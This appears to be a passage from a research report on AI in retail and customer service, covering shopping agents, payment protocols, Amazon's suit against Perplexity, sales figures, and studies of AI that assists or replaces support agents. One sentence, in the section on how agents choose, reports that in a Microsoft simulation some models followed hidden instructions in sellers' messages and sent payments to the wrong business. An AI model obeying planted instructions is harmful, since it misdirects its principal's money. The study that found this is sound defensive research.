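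These losses do not show that a human manager would have done better. Andon Labs did not give a person the same budget and a similar location, and plenty of new cafés and boutiques lose money. The café also had too few customers to pay a human manager. The kind of mistake the software made is stronger evidence against it, since few human managers would order eggs they could not cook or need a reminder of their own rules.

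Both businesses also automated a different job from the one Kurzweil described. Software did much of the manager's work, including hiring and purchasing, while people still made the coffee and greeted customers. Frey and Osborne had considered retail sales highly automatable, but these shops still needed human salespeople, whom the AI hired.

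## Shopping assistants that buy for the customer

Software that buys for the customer had its first large test over the weekend after Thanksgiving 2026 and made very few of the purchases. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same shopping days a year earlier. Agents accounted for about one in every 2,000 dollars Stripe processed, or less if Stripe's total has grown since.

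Kurzweil expected buyers' assistants to be common by 2019. They now exist, and many people use AI to decide what to buy, but shoppers still complete nearly all purchases themselves.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for a carry-on suitcase under $150 that will arrive by Friday. The agent turns the request into conditions it can check, such as price, dimensions and delivery date. It may ask the customer for missing details, such as which airline's size limit applies.

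Some agents then search product data that stores supply. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, a published set of technical rules for orders between agents and stores, requires a store to provide a file with its products, prices and stock. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol has a similar purpose, and in March 2026 Google added a shopping cart for agents and access to stores' catalogs, according to the research firm Forrester. Other agents need no cooperation from the store because they open its website, read the pages, and click and type as a person would.

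Once the agent has picked a suitcase, it needs permission to pay. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer who is present sees the final cart and signs it digitally. A customer who won't be present signs instructions in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy something within those instructions. In both cases, the signed record can serve as evidence of what the customer agreed to.

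The agent also needs a way to pay. If it uses the customer's card number, anyone who tricks the agent might obtain that number. Stripe instead issues a token that works only at one store, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Mastercard has a similar system. These limits reduce the damage from theft, but they don't help the agent choose the right product.

Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the store calculates tax and shipping, returns a total, and decides whether to accept the order. The store remains the "merchant of record", so it ships the product and handles customer support, according to Resultsense's *OpenAI Launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT with Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2025). An agent that uses the store's ordinary pages may be unable to place an order, because the store's fraud software can mistake it for a malicious bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets agents sign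 their requests so that stores can recognize them.

If the suitcase arrives broken, the customer can return it or dispute the charge, as with any other online order. Blame is harder to assign if the suitcase is exactly what the agent ordered but too big for the airline. The store did nothing wrong, and the customer gave the agent authority to buy. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviewed them. A generous return policy would solve the problem for a suitcase but not for a nonrefundable flight.

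Customers may also have less protection against fraud. Landymore cites a November 2026 TechCrunch report that more banks were telling customers who use AI agents to expect no help from the bank, even after a hack.

### Most agents use the store's own pages

Agents now place most of their orders through stores' own pages, although the protocols got much of the attention. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts the orders that agents place with stores in the company's fraud prevention network. In the week of September 7, 2026, 15% of these orders went through a store's own pages. By the week of November 23, 80% did, and the other 20% went through the protocols.

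The main reason seems to be Muse, a free assistant that Meta introduced in September. By late November, Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders in Forter's network, followed by xAI's Grok with 19%. Both buy through stores' ordinary pages. Another 18% were ChatGPT orders placed through OpenAI and Stripe's protocol.

An agent that operates websites can shop at any store that doesn't block it, while an agent that relies on a protocol can shop only at stores that have installed the protocol. But a protocol gives the agent exact prices and stock, so the agent should make fewer mistakes. Websites also change their layout, and much of their design is meant to influence human shoppers.

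### How agents choose

Researchers have tested what influences an agent's choice by changing one feature of a simulated shop at a time. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues had several models shop on a mock marketplace and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. The randomization let them separate the effects of these features on sales from the effect of the product itself.

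All the models favored products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labeled "sponsored" and more likely to choose ones the marketplace endorsed. Like people, they favored lower prices and better ratings, but how strongly varied greatly between models. A seller could therefore gain or lose many sales when its customers switched assistants, even if its products stayed the same.

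Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents. Small changes in wording sometimes increased a product's market share substantially. Human shoppers respond to position and wording too, but not all in the same way. If millions of customers use the same model, a phrase that sways the model affects purchases for all of them.

Microsoft researchers found a different bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation in which customers' agents negotiated with businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering better quality. Some models also followed hidden instructions in a seller's messages and sent their payments to the wrong business, but the strongest model tested did not.

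These experiments used models from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer crude errors. Developers may be slower to fix a preference for a particular column or phrase, because it is harder to notice than a misdirected payment.

The agents' tendency to avoid sponsored products matters because online stores earn a lot from advertising. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) also reports that bots are less susceptible to ads designed for humans. This is good for customers if the ads would have led them to worse products. But sellers may respond by spending their advertising money on product descriptions that influence agents, and customers would rarely see that influence.

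The company behind the agent may also have its own interests. Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse with fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to Landymore. A company that earns money only when the customer buys has a reason to have its agent recommend a purchase, even when the customer would be better off keeping an old suitcase.

### The rise and fall of Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users in the US buy from sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, without leaving the conversation. According to VentureBeat, each order could contain only one item at first, and more than a million stores that use Shopify's software were to be added later. OpenAI said the feature did not influence search rankings, but whether a store had enabled it was one factor in how ChatGPT ranked stores selling the same product.

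Walmart began offering about 200,000 products this way in November 2025, according to The Paypers. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was one-third that of products that required a click to Walmart's website. PPC Land describes this as one of the first hard performance figures from a major retailer testing such a system.

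We can't tell from Danker's ratio how Walmart counted shoppers. If it counted everyone who saw a buy button in ChatGPT but, for the website, only those who clicked through, the website group would have been more interested in buying from the start. Still, Walmart had the details and decided to leave. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the button's overall conversion rate at less than 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. The ratio is similar, but Walmart's figure is more reliable because a named executive gave it.

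Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants ever went live with OpenAI's Instant Checkout, according to The Keyword. OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, less than six months after its launch, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Stores could instead build their own apps inside ChatGPT or have it send shoppers to their websites. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) reports that Etsy started work on an app because it would have more control over the experience.

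OpenAI tried again on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet. It developed the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa for its personal assistants, called "dots", and released it first to US subscribers of the expensive Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without access to the actual card details, and existing card protections still cover "eligible disputes". Those protections may not cover an agent's poor choice of product. The customer must authorize each purchase and complete a security check, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

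The wallet avoids one of Instant Checkout's main problems, because stores can accept it with their existing payment systems, but they still have to make sure their websites don't block the agents. The wallet had been out for only two weeks by Black Friday, so that weekend's sales are weak evidence of whether it will succeed.

### Amazon's and Walmart's own assistants

Retailers would rather have customers talk to an assistant that the retailer controls. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT with its own assistant, Sparky, and announced plans to add Sparky to Google's Gemini. Sparky also works in Walmart's app, where it answers questions and suggests products. Amazon launched a similar assistant, Rufus, in 2024, and later let customers set a price at which Rufus would buy a product automatically.

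In October 2025, Amazon reported that customers who used its assistant Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. In early 2026, Walmart reported that users of its assistant Sparky placed orders about 35% larger than other customers.

Neither comparison shows how much the assistant increased sales, because someone who asks which vacuum cleaner is best for dog hair is probably already planning to buy one. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning a chatbot at random. The chatbot raised the share of shoppers who bought something by only about a fifth, even compared with no help at all. Rufus's effect is therefore likely well below 60%.

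### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser and continuing after Amazon told it to stop. It also argued that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience. Amazon said outside agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision whether to admit them.

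Perplexity replied that customers are entitled to choose the software they shop with, and that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same rights as the customer. It accused Amazon of bullying a smaller competitor to protect its advertising. The accusation is at least plausible, since Amazon earned more than $60 billion from advertising in 2025 and agents seem to avoid sponsored products. But Amazon could have that motive and still be right about the security risks.

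Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and the legal question is whether that was enough. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

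In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and issued a preliminary order requiring Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Perplexity appealed, and later that month the Ninth Circuit paused the order while it considered the appeal. Neither decision settled the case.

The question has become more important since then, because most agent orders now go through stores' ordinary pages. If stores may exclude any agent, an assistant will need a deal with each large retailer, and customers may have to use several assistants. Amazon is willing to work with some outside AI companies, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI that included a $50 billion investment, according to Forrester. But if stores have to admit every agent, they will bear some of the cost of other companies' errors and security failures.

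### How many purchases have moved to software

Published figures on AI shopping range from about a fifth of online sales to a few hundredths of a percent, mainly because they measure different things. From loosest to strictest, they cover store visits that began in an AI chat, sales that AI influenced, orders that customers completed within the chat, and purchases that the customer never individually approved.

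Adobe, which sells web analytics and marketing software, counts a visit to a store's site as AI traffic if the person clicked a link in an AI service or browser to get there. This misses people who read a recommendation in a chat and then type in the store's address. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year. The traffic had also doubled on Black Friday, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026).

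Adobe's Cyber Monday figures show that growth in AI traffic has slowed. Traffic multiplied by 14.7 over two years (a 1,373% increase) but only by 1.9 in the latest year, so it must have grown almost eightfold the year before. Adobe doesn't report AI's share of visits or sales, although it reports the share of online revenue from other channels, such as 31.5% for paid search and 4.5% for social media.

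Visitors who came from AI chats were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors on Cyber Monday, up from 17% a year earlier. Like the Rufus figure, this may mostly reflect which shoppers click through, since someone who has already compared five suitcases in ChatGPT is closer to a decision than someone who followed an ad on social media. Still, this figure and Walmart's experience both suggest that AI chats are better at sending customers to a store than at completing the sale.

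Salesforce reports a much larger number because it counts sales that AI influenced. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide in the week ending on Cyber Monday 2026, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost (2026). Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025) uses a broad definition of influence that includes personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service. Online stores had been recommending products automatically for two decades before language models became common.

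Judging by Salesforce's numbers, these older recommendations probably make up most of the total. The forecast was 13% above the previous year, so the 2025 figure must have been about $67 billion, or 20% of that week's sales. The share grew by only about one percentage point in a year when AI traffic roughly doubled. If most of the influenced sales came from people clicking through from AI chats, the share should have grown much faster.

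Salesforce also sells software that stores use to build shopping assistants, and it reports that stores with such assistants grow faster. In the 2025 holiday season, sales grew 6.2% at stores with an assistant and 3.9% at the others, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Record-Breaking Results*. That is 59% faster growth, but a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. In its November 2026 forecast, Salesforce put growth at stores with assistants at seven times that of the others, but the gap for the holiday week itself was 69%, as The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports. Such ratios swing widely when growth rates are low. The assistants also may not be the cause of the faster growth, since successful stores may be more able to afford new software.

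Orders that agents place are far rarer. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts them at about one order in 6,150. This is broadly consistent with Stripe's figure of one dollar in 2,000, because agents' orders are larger. The average agent order in Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

Purchases by agents have grown extremely fast, but from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, an increase that would raise a share of one order in a million to only about one in 5,000. Agent spending through Stripe reached 115 times its September 1 level, or more than $1 billion a year at the holiday rate, according to FinWave Japan (2026). Even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of US online retail sales, which are about $1.4 trillion a year.

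Stripe's data also suggest that people delegate tedious shopping, such as comparing flights, more readily than shopping many enjoy, such as buying clothes or gifts. In early and mid-November, flights, hotels and other travel made up more than 40% of agent spending. Retail became the largest category only on Black Friday, with 63%.

None of these figures show how often an agent bought something without the customer's approval. ChatGPT Wallet does not allow it, and Stripe's and Forter's totals combine purchases that customers confirmed with any that they did not. Subscriptions for coffee or printer ink have placed orders for years without asking for approval each time, but the customer chose the product in advance. Letting software choose the product requires more trust. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least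 one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

| What is counted | Latest figure | Published by | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits through a link in an AI service | Up 91% in a year on Cyber Monday 2026; no share given | Adobe | Web analytics and marketing software |
| Sales that AI influenced, including product recommendations | 21% of online sales worldwide in the same week (forecast) | Salesforce | Customer software, including shopping assistants for stores |
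| Orders that an agent placed, with or without approval | About 0.05% of payments by value | Stripe, compared with its 2025 total | Payment processing, including for agents |
| Orders that an agent placed, with or without approval | 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season; no share given | Forter | Fraud prevention for online stores |
| Purchases without the customer's approval | No public count | – | – |

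Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, told the New York Times that the technology was only three months old and that customers seemed to be coming back. FinWave Japan reported that 41% of those who used agents over the holiday weekend were first-time users. A few months of ordinary shopping will show how many of them keep using agents when there are no Black Friday deals.

Even rapid growth in purchases by shopping assistants would probably eliminate few sales jobs directly, because most online shoppers already buy without a salesperson. Travel agents and salespeople in luggage stores are at greater risk. Some of these purchases will also create work, because a customer who receives the wrong suitcase still has to contact the store.

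## AI that advises human support agents: two field studies

Some human support agents use software that suggests replies to customers. Two large studies measured the effects. At an American software company, the suggestions raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, and beginners got most of the gain. At Alibaba, they shortened conversations by only about 1% and did not change how many customers came back with the same problem.

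### A tool that learned from the best agents

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents who answer technical questions from small businesses by chat. Most of them work in the Philippines, some for outsourcing firms. A chat takes about 40 minutes, largely because the agent has to work out what is wrong.

The tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020 that was far weaker than today's. The tool's developer trained the model further on the company's past chats, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics for which it had too few past examples. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

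The company introduced the tool mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first needed a three-hour training session, and only two people gave them, so members of the same team started at different times. This allowed a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one Feigenbaum and Gross made for dial telephones, between agents with and without the tool.

After adjusting for experience and differences between individual agents, the tool raised output by 15%, or 0.3 more problems solved an hour. Without adjusting for individual differences, the gain appears to be 24%. That figure is too high because managers chose who got access and tended to pick stronger agents. Agents who later received the tool were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did.

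Managers could also have given earlier access to agents who were about to improve. To check, the researchers used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date, and found an even larger gain. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to use the tool, gave similar results. However, data on the pilot's control group were missing, so the researchers compared the chosen agents with everyone else.

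The agents worked faster without any measurable loss of quality on average. They finished each chat 8.5% sooner and handled more chats at once. The resolution rate rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

### Why beginners gained most

The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain. The top group's resolution rate and customer satisfaction even fell slightly. Experience made a similar difference. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents without the tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 problems an hour, but those who had it from the start took two. (Many articles still quote the study's first version, which put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices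 at 34%.)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spreads experts' tacit knowledge, the know-how they use but can't write down as rules. Top agents, for example, ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. A language model can pick up this habit from thousands of chats even if nobody describes it. Beginners who follow its suggestions do some of what an expert would do, while experts are mostly told to do what they already do.

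The text of the chats supports this explanation. Less skilled agents changed their writing more than top agents did, and the similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase may only reflect agents copying from the same tool. The time savings are more informative, because they were largest for moderately rare problems, at 14%, compared with 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Even new agents know how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the tool had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from.

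AI sometimes helps skilled workers more than beginners. The telemarketing bot left the hard part of each call to the salespeople, and the skilled ones gained more from it. The suggestion tool helped with the hard part, which experts could already do, so beginners gained more.

Experts followed the suggestions more often as time went on, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Perhaps they found it hard to resist an adequate, ready-made reply when they were busy. This could become a problem for the company, because it trains later versions of the tool on its experts' chats. If experts stop working out their own answers, those chats will contain fewer good new examples. The researchers found no such decline during the study.

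### Politer customers and lower turnover

Support agents often deal with customers who swear or type in capital letters. After agents got the tool, customers' messages became friendlier by half a standard deviation, as scored by another language model. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Customers were no more likely to say they would recommend the agent, so the friendlier tone may reflect smoother conversations more than better solutions.

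Agents with less than six months' experience also became less likely to leave, with an attrition rate about 10 percentage points lower than the usual 25%. This is weaker evidence than the productivity results, because a person quits only once and can't be compared with their own earlier record. Managers may also have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

### Alibaba's randomized test

Alibaba tested a similar tool on Taobao, its shopping site, from January 23 to February 19, 2024. *Generative AI in Action* reports that the company randomly gave the tool to 2,895 of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Their customers had already tried a chatbot and asked for a human, usually for help with a refund or a shipping fee.

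The tool wrote one line that diagnosed the problem and another that proposed a solution. It might suggest that the customer was asking about a delayed exchange and that the agent could offer to speed it up. Agents could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used it in 21.5% of chats.

Agents with access to the tool took 7.9% less time to identify the customer's problem. But identifying the problem usually took only about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat, and the whole chat became only 1.1% shorter. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Nearly 40% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, with or without the tool. A likely reason is that Alibaba did not change its rules on what agents could offer, so agents still couldn't give a refund the rules didn't allow, though the tool could help them explain why.

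The researchers also divided the agents into five groups by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the test. The table shows the estimated effect of access to the tool, except for response time, where it shows the effect of using the tool in every chat.

| Earlier customer ratings | Chats in which agents used the tool | Chat duration | Agent's response time, if used in every chat | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact within three days |
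|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | −12% | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second fifth | 25% | No clear change | −6% (borderline) | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | 22% | −2.3% | −13% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | 18% | No clear change | +9% | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

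The lowest-rated agents became faster and received much better ratings. The highest-rated agents replied more slowly, their ratings fell, and slightly more of their customers came back.

### Did the tool make the best agents worse?

*Generative AI in Action* attributes the top group's decline to switching between chats. Taobao's support agents handle an average of 2.7 chats at once. When top agents used the tool, they spent an estimated 27% more time on other chats before returning to the first customer, though the result is only borderline significant. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, perhaps because customers got tired of waiting and started again.

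The researchers found little support for several other explanations. Top agents with the tool did not receive less accurate diagnoses or rely on it more than other agents did, and they did not handle more chats at once than top agents without the tool. It remains unclear why the tool would make only the best agents switch more.

Regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern even if the tool had no effect. Customers rate only about 15% of chats, so an agent's earlier average is based on about 37 ratings, and luck alone would typically move it by roughly 0.3 points. The top group therefore includes some agents who had just had a lucky month. Their ratings would probably have fallen the next month anyway, while those of unlucky agents in the bottom group would have risen.

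Random assignment solves this problem if researchers compare top agents who have the tool with top agents who don't. The published tables suggest that the analysis did not fully make this comparison. The model adjusts for each agent's usual performance and for changes on each day, but apparently not for how each of the five groups would have changed without the tool. The average rating of bottom-group agents with the tool rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of the tool is 0.81. Subtracting the recovery of unlucky agents without the tool should have made the estimate smaller.

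The evidence on chat switching has the same weakness. An agent who happened to switch less than usual before the test would have replied faster, earned better ratings and been placed in the top group. When that agent's switching rose back to its normal level, the rise would look like harm from the tool.

The averages across all agents don't depend on this grouping, so they are more reliable. The case that AI narrows skill differences therefore depends mainly on the American company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and found no strong sign of it. They also measured skill with three metrics over three months, which leaves less room for luck. Their results by experience are even more convincing, because luck doesn't affect how long an agent has been in the job.

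### Why one gain was so much larger

Support agents at the two companies did very different work. Diagnosing a software fault over 40 minutes leaves much more room for useful advice than handling a refund request that follows a standard procedure. Alibaba's agents also used the tool less, but this explains little of the gap, since the researchers estimate that using it in every chat would have shortened chats by only about 4%.

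The four-week length of the Alibaba test doesn't explain much either, because most of the gain at the American company appeared in the first month. Alibaba's tool was also more than three years newer and presumably better, so the type of work seems to have mattered more than the quality of the model.

The studies also measured success differently. Repeat contact is a stricter test than the American company's resolution rate, because a customer may accept an answer and discover the next day that it doesn't work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report repeat contacts. If the tool led agents to close some chats too early, the true gain was below 15%.

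Random assignment makes the Alibaba study's average results easier to trust, but the study covered only new agents and was too short to measure turnover or learning. The American study followed agents for months, so it could also examine what they learned.

### Do the skills last without the tool?

Technical faults sometimes shut down the American company's tool for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This is consistent with people learning from the suggestions they tried.

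Chats were 15–25% shorter during outages, though, but only 10–15% shorter when the tool was working, which is suspicious because agents had no obvious reason to be faster without help. The chats during outages may have been easier, or the estimate may be off by chance, which is quite possible because outages were rare. The researchers also had no data on whether agents solved the problems in those chats.

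A study at a European financial company provides further evidence that support agents can learn from AI and then work without it. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) examines software that analyzed all of an agent's calls so that a human trainer could give better feedback. Previously, trainers had picked three calls per agent to review. Agents who received the new training handled calls about 10% faster, even though the software gave them no suggestions during calls. The gain was 17% for newer agents and 7% for experienced ones. Only two of the company's five teams used the new training, so differences between teams could have affected the result. The training continued throughout the study, so the results don't show how long the improvement would last if the training stopped.

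Experiments outside call centers are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) covers 1,222 people who worked on arithmetic and reading problems. People who had AI and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, describes a study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not.

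*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who worked more on their own improved more. Support agents who followed AI suggestions closely seem to have learned the most, which looks like the opposite result. The difference may come from how much thinking people still do. A support agent has to decide whether a suggestion fits and then sees how the customer reacts, while someone who asks for the answer to a puzzle may learn only the answer.

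This advantage could shrink if agents send suggestions without reading them carefully. At Alibaba, the share of chats in which agents sent the tool's text unchanged rose steadily over the four weeks, while the share in which they edited it stayed about the same. Agents may have come to trust the tool for good reason, or they may have been checking it less.

An outage of a few hours also can't show whether agents would keep their skills after months without the tool. In *AI-Assisted Service Work*, Jia and Shan proposed a six-month experiment with 300 customer service representatives, some of whom would have regular days without AI. A study like this would be especially useful to workers, who may move to an employer that doesn't have the tool.

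### What higher output means for jobs

Neither study measured how the AI affected the number of people the company employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the American company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. A 15% gain in output per hour implies a similar reduction of 13%, since 1 / 1.15 = 0.87. With that gain, the number of problems would have to grow by 15% to keep the hours unchanged.

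A company can also use the gain to shorten its queues. Suppose it employs 100 support agents and has enough work to keep 90 of them busy at any time. If each becomes 15% more productive, the same work keeps only 78 busy. The company could cut 13 jobs and leave waiting times about the same, or keep everyone and have 22 agents, instead of 10, free to take the next customer.

At Alibaba, the possible labor savings are much smaller. If labor fell in proportion to chat length, the company would need about one fewer agent in every 100. Even this is uncertain, because agents work on several chats at once, so a shorter chat doesn't necessarily take less of their time.

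Pay could fall even if employment doesn't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain in their review that technology can raise wages when it takes over the less expert parts of a job, because the remaining work requires more skill. It can lower wages when it makes expert skills available to more people, because more applicants can then do the job. The American company's tool fits the second case. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't, which gives an employer less reason to pay for experience. The tool also makes beginners more attractive to hire, so employment could rise while pay for experienced agents falls.

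The American company's agents may have earned more in the short run. Bonuses, which managers estimated at 20–40% of a typical agent's pay, depended on targets for measures such as speed and resolution rate. But the managers also said companies commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them. Agents would then have to work at the new pace to earn the old bonus. The researchers had no pay data to show whether this happened.

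Lower turnover means fewer openings for people looking for work. If 15 of every 100 new agents leave instead of 25, the company has 10 fewer vacancies to fill, even if it employs as many people as before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that companies could respond to more productive beginners by hiring more of them or by developing AI that replaces them. Employment among young support agents would tend to rise if companies hired more beginners and would fall if they replaced them. Replacement was limited in 2020 because GPT-3 still needed a human to reject its bad suggestions. With much stronger models, a company can use its best agents' chats to train software that answers customers directly.

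## AI that answers customers without a human

In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent handle some of its support chats, with a human ready to take over. Those chats were shorter and customers rated them much lower, but they were not clearly more likely to come back with the same problem. AI looks better in experiments that compare it with an older phone menu or chatbot rather than with people.

### Alibaba lets AI run the chat

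Wang and colleagues followed 647 support agents on Taobao. The company randomly chose 302 of them to work with the AI agent from August 15 to 31, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The study estimated the effects with another difference-in-differences comparison, using the first half of August as the baseline.

The AI agent worked out what the customer wanted, decided on the next step and carried it out, using the same standard procedures as the human staff. It handled only standardized problems, and just 5.8% of the chats in the study qualified. Monitoring software alerted a human support agent, who was also answering other customers, when a chat seemed likely to fail. The support agent could also step in without an alert.

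In qualifying chats, average duration fell by about 15% and ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The seven-day repeat-contact rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with an increase of 5 points. The rise became statistically significant when the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day. The drop in ratings is therefore much more certain than the finding that AI solved as many problems as humans did.

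### When humans stepped in

The AI agent finished only 35% of its 11,069 chats alone, or about 2% of all chats. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that humans handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Chat duration | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
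| Software flagged a problem the AI agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 percentage points |
| A support agent took over before any alert | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (borderline) |

(The paper gives different percentages for duration, including a 64.6% reduction in the first row, because it reads changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages. The table converts them.)

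These comparisons are weaker than the randomized ones. The researchers matched each AI chat to a human one with similar characteristics, but they couldn't know which of the human chats would have gone badly with AI. The third row therefore compares already frustrated customers to a mix of calm and frustrated ones, so it probably exaggerates the harm.

The bias is in the opposite direction for chats that the AI agent finished alone. These went smoothly enough that nobody intervened, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower than human chats, including those that went badly. Chats the AI agent finished alone account for well over half of the overall drop in ratings. These customers came back no more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the AI agent communicated. That is plausible, but customers who gave up would not have come back either.

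Frustrated customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI agent before a human took over, compared with three when the software flagged a technical problem. The support agents then sent fewer messages, 8.9 instead of 10.0, and tried less hard to find a solution. The researchers think the support agents saw little hope of resolving these conversations. Chats went better when support agents took over earlier, but they chose when to step in and may have picked the chats they could still resolve.

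### Most of the time saved was in other chats

The average duration of all chats, including the large majority that AI did not handle, fell by 3.2%. By a rough calculation, chats that qualified for AI account for only about a third of this decline. The rest came from chats that humans handled alone, which became 1.8% shorter and received ratings 0.09 points higher. With AI handling some of their customers, support agents switched away from the others less often.

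A 3.2% reduction would at best let 97 support agents do the work of 100, and agents also had to supervise the AI agent. Alibaba evidently considered the system worthwhile, because it gave all its support agents the system the day after the experiment ended. Today's models are much stronger and could presumably handle a larger share of chats. Every chat had a human supervisor, so the experiment can't show how customers would react if no human were available.

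Alibaba could also have some employees only supervise AI. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice trouble sooner, but they would spend the whole day with customers the AI had already failed to help. They might also forget how to handle ordinary problems, and the benefit to other chats would disappear.

### Voice AI in place of a phone menu

A large telecommunications company replaced its recorded phone menu with voice AI that let callers say what they wanted. Wang, Huang and colleagues found in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (2020) that calls became longer but complaints fell. For simple requests, complaints fell even among customers who had never used the system, but for complex ones they fell only as customers learned to use it. Callers complained more and asked for a human more often when the software misheard them.

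That early version of the study found no significant increase in requests for a human, but the version published in 2023 found a temporary one. The increase may have faded because callers got used to the system or because the company improved it.

T-Tech's 2026 experiment also compared AI with an older automated system, a scripted chatbot. Neither study shows that customers would be happy to lose access to people, because a phone menu is much easier to improve on than a support agent. Some of the drop in complaints could have come from better access to people, since asking for a human aloud is easier than finding the right menu option.

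### Testing AI on simulated customers

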